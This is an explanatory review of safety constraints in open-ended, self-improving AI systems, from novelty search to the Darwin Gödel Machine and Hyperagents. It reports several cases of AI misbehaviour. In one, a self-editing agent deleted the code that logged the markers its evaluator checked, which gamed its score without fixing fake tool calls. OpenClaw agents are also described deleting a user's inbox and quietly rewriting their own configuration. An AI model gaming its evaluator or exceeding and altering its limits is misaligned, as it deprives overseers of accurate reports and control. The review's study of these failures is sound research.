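# Open-endedness and safety constraints in self-improving AI systems

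## What do open-endedness, self-improvement and inductive bias mean?

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and meaningful things without a fixed end point. Biological evolution is the standard example, and human technology is another. The term became prominent in the study of artificial life, where researchers build simulated organisms in software. Machine-learning researchers have since tried to achieve open-endedness with systems that invent their own tasks, designs, proofs or programs. Some of these systems are also self-improving, meaning they change their own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), tools or learning procedure and keep some of the changes.

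Such systems are hard to make safe because nobody can list in advance what they will produce. A common response is to include a fixed component, a part the system cannot change, such as the sandbox it runs in or the test suite it must pass. A fixed component protects against some failures, but it also builds in an assumption about where good results will come from. Machine learning researchers have long called built-in assumptions inductive bias, and they have developed a body of theory about learners that have the wrong ones or none.

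### Open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness precisely enough to test, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) uses that definition to analyze risks. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$, which can be anything it outputs, such as programs, designs, proofs or agents. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes next. The observer's loss $\ell(t,T)$ is the size of the error when a model built from the first $t$ artifacts predicts the later artifact $X_T$ with no further updating. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over any randomness in the system.

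The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's model at any time $t$ and pick any later artifact $X_T$. Somewhere further on there is an artifact $X_{T'}$ that the frozen model predicts worse. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

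Here the artifact $X_T$ stays the same and the history grows. An observer predicts $X_T$ better after seeing the artifacts up to a later time $t'$ than after seeing only those up to $t$. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

A small example shows why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. Let each artifact be a single digit, 0 or 1, and let the loss be the squared error. If the digits are fair coin flips, a sensible observer predicts the share of ones so far, and the expected loss after $t$ flips is $1/4 + 1/(4t)$. The first term comes from the coin's randomness, which the observer can't reduce. The second comes from the observer's imperfect estimate and shrinks with experience, so the loss falls from 0.275 after ten flips to 0.2525 after a hundred. The coin is therefore learnable. But its flips aren't novel, because the loss doesn't depend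 on $T$, the index of the flip being predicted, so after a hundred flips the millionth is exactly as hard to predict as the 101st. Hughes and colleagues conclude the same about a television showing random static.

If the digits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, an observer who looks for repeats learns the rule after a few digits, and the loss is zero for every later artifact. Later artifacts are no harder to predict, so novelty fails again. Strictly speaking, learnability fails too, because the loss cannot fall below zero. A television that keeps being switched to an arbitrary new channel has the opposite problem. Each switch may well surprise the viewer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not help the viewer predict it.

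A random walk can pass both tests, although nobody would call it a source of discoveries. If a number moves up or down by one at random at each step, and an observer predicts that it will stay at its last observed value, the expected squared error is exactly $T-t$. This error grows as the artifact moves further into the future and shrinks as the observer catches up, so both inequalities hold. Hughes and colleagues leave the question of value to the loss function, treating the features the observer has chosen to learn about as the interesting ones. Their definition therefore depends heavily on a choice it doesn't constrain, and the observer must make that choice before knowing anything about the system.

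Whether a system is open-ended also depends on what the observer knows and can understand. In their example, a system that designs aircraft is open-ended for an aerospace engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't understand the designs, and possibly not for an alien who knows so much about the subject that the designs aren't new. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, so it counts as open-ended only over that period. Once humans can no longer understand the artifacts a system produces, it stops being open-ended for them, and at about the same point they lose the ability to supervise it.

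A system can also meet the definition, and keep surprising its observers for a long time, without discovering every simple thing worth finding. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself, is one of the paper's examples of open-ended learning. Other researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and that amateurs can learn.

### Self-improvement

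*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes present-day AI agents as having two parts, the weights of a language model or similar network and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around that network. Self-improvement is then a lasting change to either part, caused by the agent's own activity. A conversation held in the agent's working memory does not count, because the agent discards it when the task ends.

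The changes differ in depth. The shallowest are to prompts, stored memories and tools, and these are quick to make and easy to undo. Changes to the program code that ties these together go deeper. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, works at this level, and *SIA* (2026) lists it among systems that edit the scaffold but not the weights. In the system that *SIA* introduces, one component chooses at each step whether to rewrite the scaffold or update the weights.

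A model's weights normally change through a training procedure that engineers wrote, even when the model generates its own training data. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that instead edits its weights directly, without training, and tests each edit in paired comparisons.

The learning rule, which turns experience into new weights or new code, is deeper still. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) treats it as one of five separate axes of self-modification. The others are the set of functions the learner can represent, its architecture, the computing substrate it runs on, and the mechanism that selects and approves changes. Every other change has to pass through this last mechanism, the acceptance gate, so a system that can rewrite its own gate can, in principle, make any other change acceptable.

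People have sometimes decided which of a self-improving system's changes to keep. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. Ren and colleagues recount that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules by hand.

How deeply a system modifies itself is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Ren and colleagues count safety constraints as part of the scaffold's control logic, alongside routing and scheduling. A system allowed to rewrite its whole scaffold may therefore rewrite those constraints too, unless someone exempts them. A one-line change to a prompt may matter more than a month of extra training.

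### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner sees three points, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and must predict the height of the curve at $x = 2$. If it can use only straight lines, the best fit is the flat line $y = 2/3$, and the prediction is 2/3. If it can also use squares, $y = x^2$ fits perfectly and the prediction is 4. With cubes allowed, every curve of the form

$$y = x^2 + c\,(x^3 - x)$$

passes through all three points, whatever the value of $c$. At $x = 2$ the height is $4 + 6c$, which can be any number at all. The three points no longer settle the prediction, and something other than the data has to pick $c$.

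*Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) defines inductive bias broadly, as anything that influences how a learner draws inferences from its training examples. It cites Mitchell's 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, for the point that a learner without any bias can do no better than random guessing on examples it has not seen.

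The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s put this in mathematical form. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors on one history, one error on three, two errors on three and three errors on one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong exactly half the time, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far. A matching theorem for search, where the task is to find a good solution, shows that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

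Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. The averages treat all histories as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. For search, Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that when all problems in a finite set are equally likely, methods tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidate solutions always yields another problem in the set. Problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet this condition.

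In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give evidence that real datasets are highly compressible, which uniformly random ones almost never are, and that a single general preference for simple explanations works across many unrelated fields. For instance, image-recognition networks generalised well on tables of flight delays and advertising clicks that the researchers had rearranged into pictures.

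David Wolpert, who proved the original No Free Lunch theorems, accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats the uniform average over problems as a tool for comparing methods, not a description of reality. How well a method performs depends on how closely it matches the problems it is used on, and knowing that those problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose a method.

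The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldblum and colleagues reject the idea that every field needs its own specially tailored learner, but they do so by defending one particular bias, towards simplicity. Neither side's learner is free of bias. For a designer of self-improving systems, the practical question is which biases to fix and how firmly.

How firmly a learner holds its bias matters. If we add a fourth point, (2, 10), to the example, the cubic with $c = 1$ passes through it. A learner restricted to squares cannot fit all four points, and more data of the same kind will not help, because the right curve is outside its range. The alternative is to allow high powers but add a penalty on each coefficient to the loss, with larger penalties for higher powers. Among the cubics through the first three points, the penalty is smallest at $c = 0$, so this learner also starts out predicting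 4. It can change its prediction when the fourth point arrives, provided the loss gives fit enough weight relative to the penalty.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the penalty a soft bias and the cap a restriction bias. Wilson fitted an order-2 polynomial, an order-15 polynomial, and an order-15 polynomial with such a penalty to three problems of differing complexity. The penalised version matched or beat the other two at every dataset size. Wilson also reports that in neural networks, a soft preference for symmetry often did as well as a hard-wired one when the data were exactly symmetric, and did significantly better when the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

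All this favours soft biases when prediction is the goal. The argument applies only partly to safety, because enough evidence can override a soft preference. A limit may not be much of a safeguard if a large enough gain in test scores can override it.

Labelled examples can sometimes reveal that a restriction is wrong. Utgoff and Mitchell considered a program that learns when a certain method will solve an integral. The method works for odd powers of the cosine, but the program's language had no term for "odd integer", so no description could cover the fifth and seventh powers and leave out the even ones. If the labels are right and no available description fits them, the language must be wrong. An open-ended search never produces the designs it cannot express, and it often has no labels that would reveal the restriction.

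A self-improving system can also revise its biases, for instance by raising the highest power it may use. Wang and colleagues use this case to distinguish two kinds of self-modification. Switching to a faster fitting procedure changes how the learner searches the curves it already has, while raising the highest power gives it new curves. If the system accepts every increase that improves the score, the learner's capacity can grow without limit. The usual measure of capacity is VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. Revising a bias also requires a bias. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins, describes the process as a search among biases, which itself needs a starting point and some preference among them.

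### What a safeguard can hold fixed

The designers of a coding agent that rewrites its own program can limit what it may do in the world, by running it in a sandbox with no network access or by making it ask a person before it deletes a file. They can also limit what it may search over, for example by letting it edit its tools but not its memory system, or by capping how many lines can change between versions. Finally, they can fix what counts as an improvement, by choosing the evaluator (the tests or judges that score each variant) and the score a variant needs to pass the acceptance gate.

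Proposals for open-ended systems already use several of these. Sheth and colleagues suggest restricting action through sandboxes and limits on real-world interventions. They also suggest restricting search by confining exploration to behaviour close to what is already known to be safe, and by setting complexity budgets for artifacts.

These constraints block ideas at different stages. With a limit on action, the agent can still come up with an idea but may be unable to run the experiment that would show its worth. A limit on search keeps the idea from appearing at all. Under a fixed standard of improvement, the idea appears but scores badly and the system discards it, though someone could still find it afterwards. In practice, one rule often acts as more than one kind of constraint. If the sandbox has no network, every program that needs one fails its tests, so the restriction on action also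 acts as a standard of improvement.

A rule is fixed only if it is stored where the system's own operation cannot change it. Sheth and colleagues recount a reported incident with OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's email, which had instructions to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software that compressed the memory dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. In another report, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

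## Why might a safeguard also block discovery?

Evolutionary algorithms usually breed from the candidates that score best on some measure of progress towards a goal. If reaching the goal requires going through candidates that score worse at first, the algorithm discards the ones it needs. Researchers call such a measure deceptive. A safeguard that keeps the evaluator unchanged and accepts only higher-scoring variants selects in the same way, so experiments on deceptive measures are useful starting evidence.

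### Deceptive objectives

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the example of a Chinese finger trap. The obvious move is to pull your fingers apart, but you have to push them together first to get free. Pushing them together is a stepping stone, a step that has little value in itself but leads to a valuable result later. A score based on how far apart the fingers are would not reward it.

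Their alternative, novelty search, drops the objective and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

The neighbours $\mu_i$ come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were unusually novel when they first appeared. If $k=2$ and the two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 3, the candidate scores 2.

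Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot in a maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest wall, four showed the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned these readings into movement. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. One version of the experiment scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. Another ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. A control version assigned scores at random. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot on the right path had to pass through places that scored much worse on closeness to the goal.

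| Basis of the score | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40, after 56,334 evaluations on average | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40, after 18,274 evaluations on average | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than rewarding nothing in particular. The difference was similar but smaller in a harder task, where two-legged robots had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as they could. Over 50 runs, the novelty-driven robots averaged 4.04 metres, while those scored on distance averaged 2.88. A distance score penalises early attempts at a swinging gait because they tend to end in a fall.

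Novelty search has an inductive bias because someone must decide what counts as different behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which lumps together places on opposite sides of the maze, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. When they recorded only which square of a coarse grid the robot ended in, it still found solutions reliably, even with four squares. The grid discarded far more detail but kept distant places distinct. Whether a fixed component leaves out the stepping stones may therefore matter more than how much it leaves out.

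The last column of the table shows that constraints can help discovery. With two outer walls removed, robots could wander off into empty space, where every new resting place counted as novel, and novelty search almost never solved the maze. Lehman and Stanley conclude that novelty search works best where the task itself limits what can happen, and they suggest adding minimum requirements where it doesn't.

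A closer analogue of a strict acceptance gate comes from biology. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. In some populations, they replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. The unrestricted populations became much fitter. The researchers then traced the ancestry of the most successful program in each population and undid its harmful mutations to see what each had contributed. Covert recounts that across 50 populations, each evolving for 45,000 generations, only 36 harmful mutations had combined with a later one to produce a net gain. Only 11 of these were necessary for the population's further evolution, and nobody could have identified them beforehand.

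*From Bad to Good* (Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers, 2006) reports a similar result in simulated RNA molecules, where initially harmful mutations built up almost as fast as beneficial ones without slowing progress.

In these experiments, "harmful" means "scores worse", not "dangerous". The results are evidence against a gate that requires every version to beat the one before. They are much weaker evidence against a gate that rejects any version that deletes a user's files. That gate would block discoveries only if file-deleting versions were stepping stones to something good, which none of these experiments tested.

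### Steering a search indirectly

The maze robots had a known goal, so an experimenter could check whether they reached it, but the designer of an open-ended system often cannot write the goal down. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that are closely aligned in ordinary machine learning. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressures the designer builds into the search. If the search produces agents that learn, the agent incentives are what those agents come to pursue.

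The designer of an image classifier wants accurate labels and can reward them directly. In an open-ended search, the designer has to guess more about which incentives will eventually lead to something worthwhile. Someone hoping to evolve intelligence, for example, might reward survival and reproduction instead of intelligence itself. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore compare the designer to an economic regulator or a research funding agency. A regulator can change what firms find profitable but doesn't design their products. Similarly, a safety rule for an open-ended system often acts on the conditions of the search and only indirectly on the artifact that might do harm.

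Ecoffet and colleagues apply the framework to biological evolution, treating beneficial general intelligence as its ideal objective. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans developed agent incentives such as hunger and sexual desire, which once served reproduction but no longer reliably do, as birth control and obesity show. Safety researchers usually treat this kind of gap as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues think it produced much of what people value, because humans could use reason to question their drives and pursue justice, art or love instead of maximum reproduction. An agent tied tightly to a flawed objective might never do that, and safety researchers commonly worry that a powerful optimiser will pursue a trivial goal to disastrous lengths.

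Their reading is attractive to humans, who judge the outcome by human values. A designer who had wanted maximum reproduction would call the same history a loss of control. The designers of an AI system are in the same position, and they can't assume an agent that outgrows its incentives will move towards their values.

People have had mixed success steering living systems. They bred wolves for docility to produce dogs, and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders could look at each generation and choose the parents of the next, while the people who released the toads made a single decision that they had no practical way to reverse. This suggests that designers have a better chance of steering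 a system when they select repeatedly among finished artifacts inside an enclosure than when they adjust the conditions once and let the system run.

Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies trying to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what and who may know about it, and progress suffers. They don't know which arrangement between these two is best. They offer few confident recommendations, but they propose experiments to test how much small changes in a search alter its results.

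### Must safety, speed and novelty trade off?

Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They define speed as the rate at which a system generates artifacts, novelty as how original the artifacts are, and safety as keeping to constraints and avoiding harmful outcomes. In the caption to their diagram, they claim only that the three cannot all be maximised at once.

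The caption's claim is easy to accept, because goals that conflict anywhere usually can't all be at their maximum. The stronger version fails for any system with slack. If a coding agent spends half its time recreating variants it already has, filtering out duplicates frees computing time for new variants and more safety tests, and all three goals can improve.

Sheth and colleagues assert the trilemma without deriving it. They derive unpredictability from the definition of novelty, but an unpredictable system isn't necessarily unsafe. A system that composed ever more surprising chess problems, for example, would hurt nobody. The researchers acknowledge a similar gap, noting that a loss of alignment over time does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

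Their evidence is the growth of OpenClaw, the agent software whose lapses they also describe. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. These figures fit the trilemma, but they would also fit ordinary careless engineering. They include no measure of novelty and no comparison with a slower release.

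One can derive a trade-off by adding an assumption about checking. Suppose reviewers have $H$ hours a week, the system proposes $s$ changes a week, and a change with novelty $n$ takes $c(n)$ hours to check, with unfamiliar changes taking longer. The share of changes they can check is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{H}{s\,c(n)}\right).$$

In 40 hours, reviewers can check 80 routine changes at half an hour each, or ten novel ones at four hours each. Once they reach that limit, any further increase in speed or novelty leaves more changes unchecked. Below the limit, they can still check every change, and better checking tools raise the limit.

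Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves a trade-off for gates that classify each proposed change to a model's weights as safe or unsafe. Suppose a gate's scores for safe and unsafe changes each follow a bell curve, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. To accept at most one in a million unsafe changes, the designers must set the threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. That is 3.75 above the average safe score, so only about 87 in a million safe changes pass.

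A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe avoids this limit. Scrivens tried one on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It accepted 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided the estimates of how sharply the model responds to changes in its weights were correct. The proof relies on keeping each accepted change within a small distance of a version already known to be safe. Scrivens measures how many improvements the gate accepts, but not how new they are, so a proof-based gate could still keep the search near its starting point.

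A safeguard can slow a search without putting any discovery out of reach, as long as each discovery has at least one route that the safeguard doesn't block. For example, a system that looks for mathematical proofs probably loses little if it can't access anyone's email. Hughes and colleagues go further and treat safety as part of the minimum specification of a useful open-ended system, because people can't supervise or learn from artifacts they don't understand. They also want designers to be able to direct the search, partly because an undirected search may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. But they say that directing a system effectively while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

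### Does open-ended search make systems safer?

Some researchers see open-endedness mainly as helping safety. Rainbow Teaming uses an open-ended search to generate diverse prompts that make a language model misbehave. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that synthetic data from Rainbow Teaming improved model safety. Sheth and colleagues call this an important positive case, but argue that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict once a system moves beyond the conditions it was tested in.

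Both points can be true, because the cases differ. The artifacts in Rainbow Teaming are prompts, and the search doesn't rewrite itself. Rainbow Teaming is good evidence that a search with very limited powers can still find useful surprises, but it provides little evidence about an agent that edits its own code.

Others hope that groups of agents will regulate themselves by settling into cooperative behaviour. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely constrained run. The evidence so far supports them. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds reports of safety declining whether agents change their models, memories, tools or workflows. In one case, SEAgent, which learns to operate software through the screen, went from completing 39.5% of unsafe tasks on a test set to 55.3%. The survey leaves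 open whether any loop without human input can preserve a safety property.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that none can. Their trilemma is different: a society of agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from people and unchanging safety. If $\pi^*$ stands for human safety standards and $\Theta_t$ for the state of the system at round $t$, isolation means that each new state depends on the standards only through the previous state. A standard result in information theory then gives

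$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much the state reveals about the standards. The system can't gain information about human standards, but the inequality allows it to keep all it has. To argue that it loses some, they add that each round trains on a finite sample, and behaviour missing from the sample gets no reinforcement. A safety test that people wrote at the start and the system cannot alter would keep part of that information in every round. Their argument is therefore a reason to hold something fixed, and it doesn't involve novelty at all.

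### Does constraining the search defeat its purpose?

A more sceptical objection is that open-ended systems are so hard to constrain that safeguards will either fail or remove the reason for building them. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) gives this some support. It discusses hypothetical systems that could extend their own standards of evaluation, and concludes that the same mechanism would make them both open-ended and difficult to constrain. It still recommends building in human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start.

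Sheth and colleagues reply to the sceptics that they don't want to restrict open-ended development broadly, and that finding risks early can prevent both harm and heavy-handed regulation later. This is reasonable, but the sceptics' objection is about whether constraints can work. The maze and fox examples are a better reply to that. Walls made the maze search far more successful, and breeders produced tame foxes without knowing in advance which genes would make them tame. But neither example involved a system that could rewrite its own constraints, and the sceptics have a stronger case about systems that can.

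### Clune's case for doing the work

Jeff Clune, one of the field's best-known advocates, has been open about its dangers. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed algorithms that would generate general AI by automatically learning the architecture, the learning rule and the training environments. He conceded that this is more dangerous than building AI piece by piece, because success might come suddenly, the designers would have less control over the AI's values, and the AI would probably be harder to understand. Clune has since co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI.

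In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues that the benefits are likely to outweigh the harms, and points to cures for disease, material abundance and nearly free education. These benefits would be enormous, but whether to build the technology now also depends on how much risk a delay would remove and how much suffering it would prolong, neither of which Clune estimates.

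Clune also considers self-improving AI inevitable, and therefore argues that people who care about safety should be among those building it. But Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", in a statement quoted by Stuff, a South African technology site. Anthropic also wants AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

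The 2019 essay weakens the inevitability argument. In it, Clune wrote that very few scientists were pursuing this path and urged society to invest substantially more in it. If advocacy and new companies can speed the work up, its pace is at least partly a matter of choice. One could still make the weaker argument that if others are going to build such systems anyway, careful builders might make them safer. But this justifies joining in only if the benefit of the extra care outweighs the time lost by speeding up the work.

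Clune's remaining reason is that open-ended methods can themselves find and repair weaknesses in AI models. Besides Rainbow Teaming, the essay cites Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play, which search for surprising abilities and failures in leading models. Clune says Recursive will prioritise safety and expand its safety work as needed when the technology becomes more powerful, which leaves the company to judge how much is needed.

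## Which parts of self-improving agents are fixed, and what happens when they are freed?

Unlike the maze robots and digital organisms, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to build, can rewrite at least part of the search that produced it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this coding agent edits itself and keeps an archive of every working version. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin version tests each change on programming tasks instead.

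### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one simple agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The agent can edit the code that defines its own tools, prompts and workflow. Each iteration produces one new agent in four steps.

The system first draws a parent at random from the archive. An agent that solves a share $\alpha$ of its benchmark tasks and already has $n$ working children gets the weight

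$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system picks the weaker agent slightly more often. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

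The self-edit then begins with a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which reads the log of a task the parent failed and the task's official tests, and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. A parent with better editing tools should therefore be better at making children.

The child then takes its tests in stages, because a full test is expensive. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, it first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.

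Finally, the child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. This acceptance rule is very loose, since the child doesn't have to beat its parent or any other agent. A low score makes an agent less likely to reproduce but doesn't remove it from the archive.

The agent cannot change its language model's weights, the o1 diagnosis step, the selection formula, the archive rules or the benchmark, and it runs in a sandbox with time limits. Only some of these restrictions are for safety. Zhang, Hu and colleagues fixed the selection and archive rules because their computing budget was limited, and they expected that evolving those rules as well could take exponentially more computation.

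### What the archive and the self-edits contributed

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. A separate run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could view selected lines of a file, replace a specific piece of text, and choose the best of several attempts at a task.

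Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or freeze one component to see what it contributes. The Polyglot figures here come from the smaller task set used during the search, on which the initial agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
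| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive barely improved on the initial agent, but it also lost the benefit of selection, because it accepted each new working agent however badly that agent scored and could not return to an earlier one. The version that always branches from the best agent is a better test of whether low-scoring stepping stones matter, because it still builds on good results and lacks only the freedom to build on worse ones. That freedom added about ten percentage points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot, and letting improved agents make the edits added about as much.

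The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent shows how this can happen. The agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but their line later produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A gate requiring improvement at every step would have ended that line at iteration 4, though the system might have found another route.

The dips may be partly noise. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points. But noise doesn't justify the strict gate, which would also reject a good agent that scored low by chance.

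The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. The main SWE-bench result comes from a single run. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so performance is at least consistent there. The systems compared ran for the same number of iterations but at different costs. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the versions with a frozen editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each. Better agents tend to use more computation per task, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

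The evolved agents' gains also transferred unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, against 19.0% for the initial agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot, where o3-mini had done the tasks, scored 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6% for the initial agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both results as evidence of general improvement. The SWE-bench result supports that, but the Polyglot gain of about one point suggests that many of the changes to that agent had compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

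### A fixed evaluator that read editable records

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried the system on a problem closer to safety. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. The researchers wanted agents that would prevent this, so they had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted the tool call as fake.

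Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the fakes. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the code that logged the markers, against instructions, which left the evaluator with nothing to detect but did not fix the underlying problem.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent during self-modification, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible. But the evaluator depended on markers produced by code that the agent could rewrite. Designers who want to hold an evaluator fixed also have to protect the records it relies on.

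### Making the meta agent editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's task is coding, and rewriting itself is also coding, so practice at one helps with the other. An agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at rewriting its own program. The o1 diagnosis step also fits poorly outside coding, because its designers wrote it for coding benchmarks.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removes that step by putting the task agent, which does the work, and the meta agent, which proposes changes, into a single program that the meta agent can rewrite. The meta agent can therefore change how it looks for improvements as well as how the system does the task. It starts with little more than the results of earlier tests, the number of iterations left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

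The editable parts include prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the language model. The fixed parts include the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say these parts are fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They add that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if that is only its hardware.

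The system ran for 100 iterations on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised writing rewards for walking, and the final test was to write one for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

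| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Frozen meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

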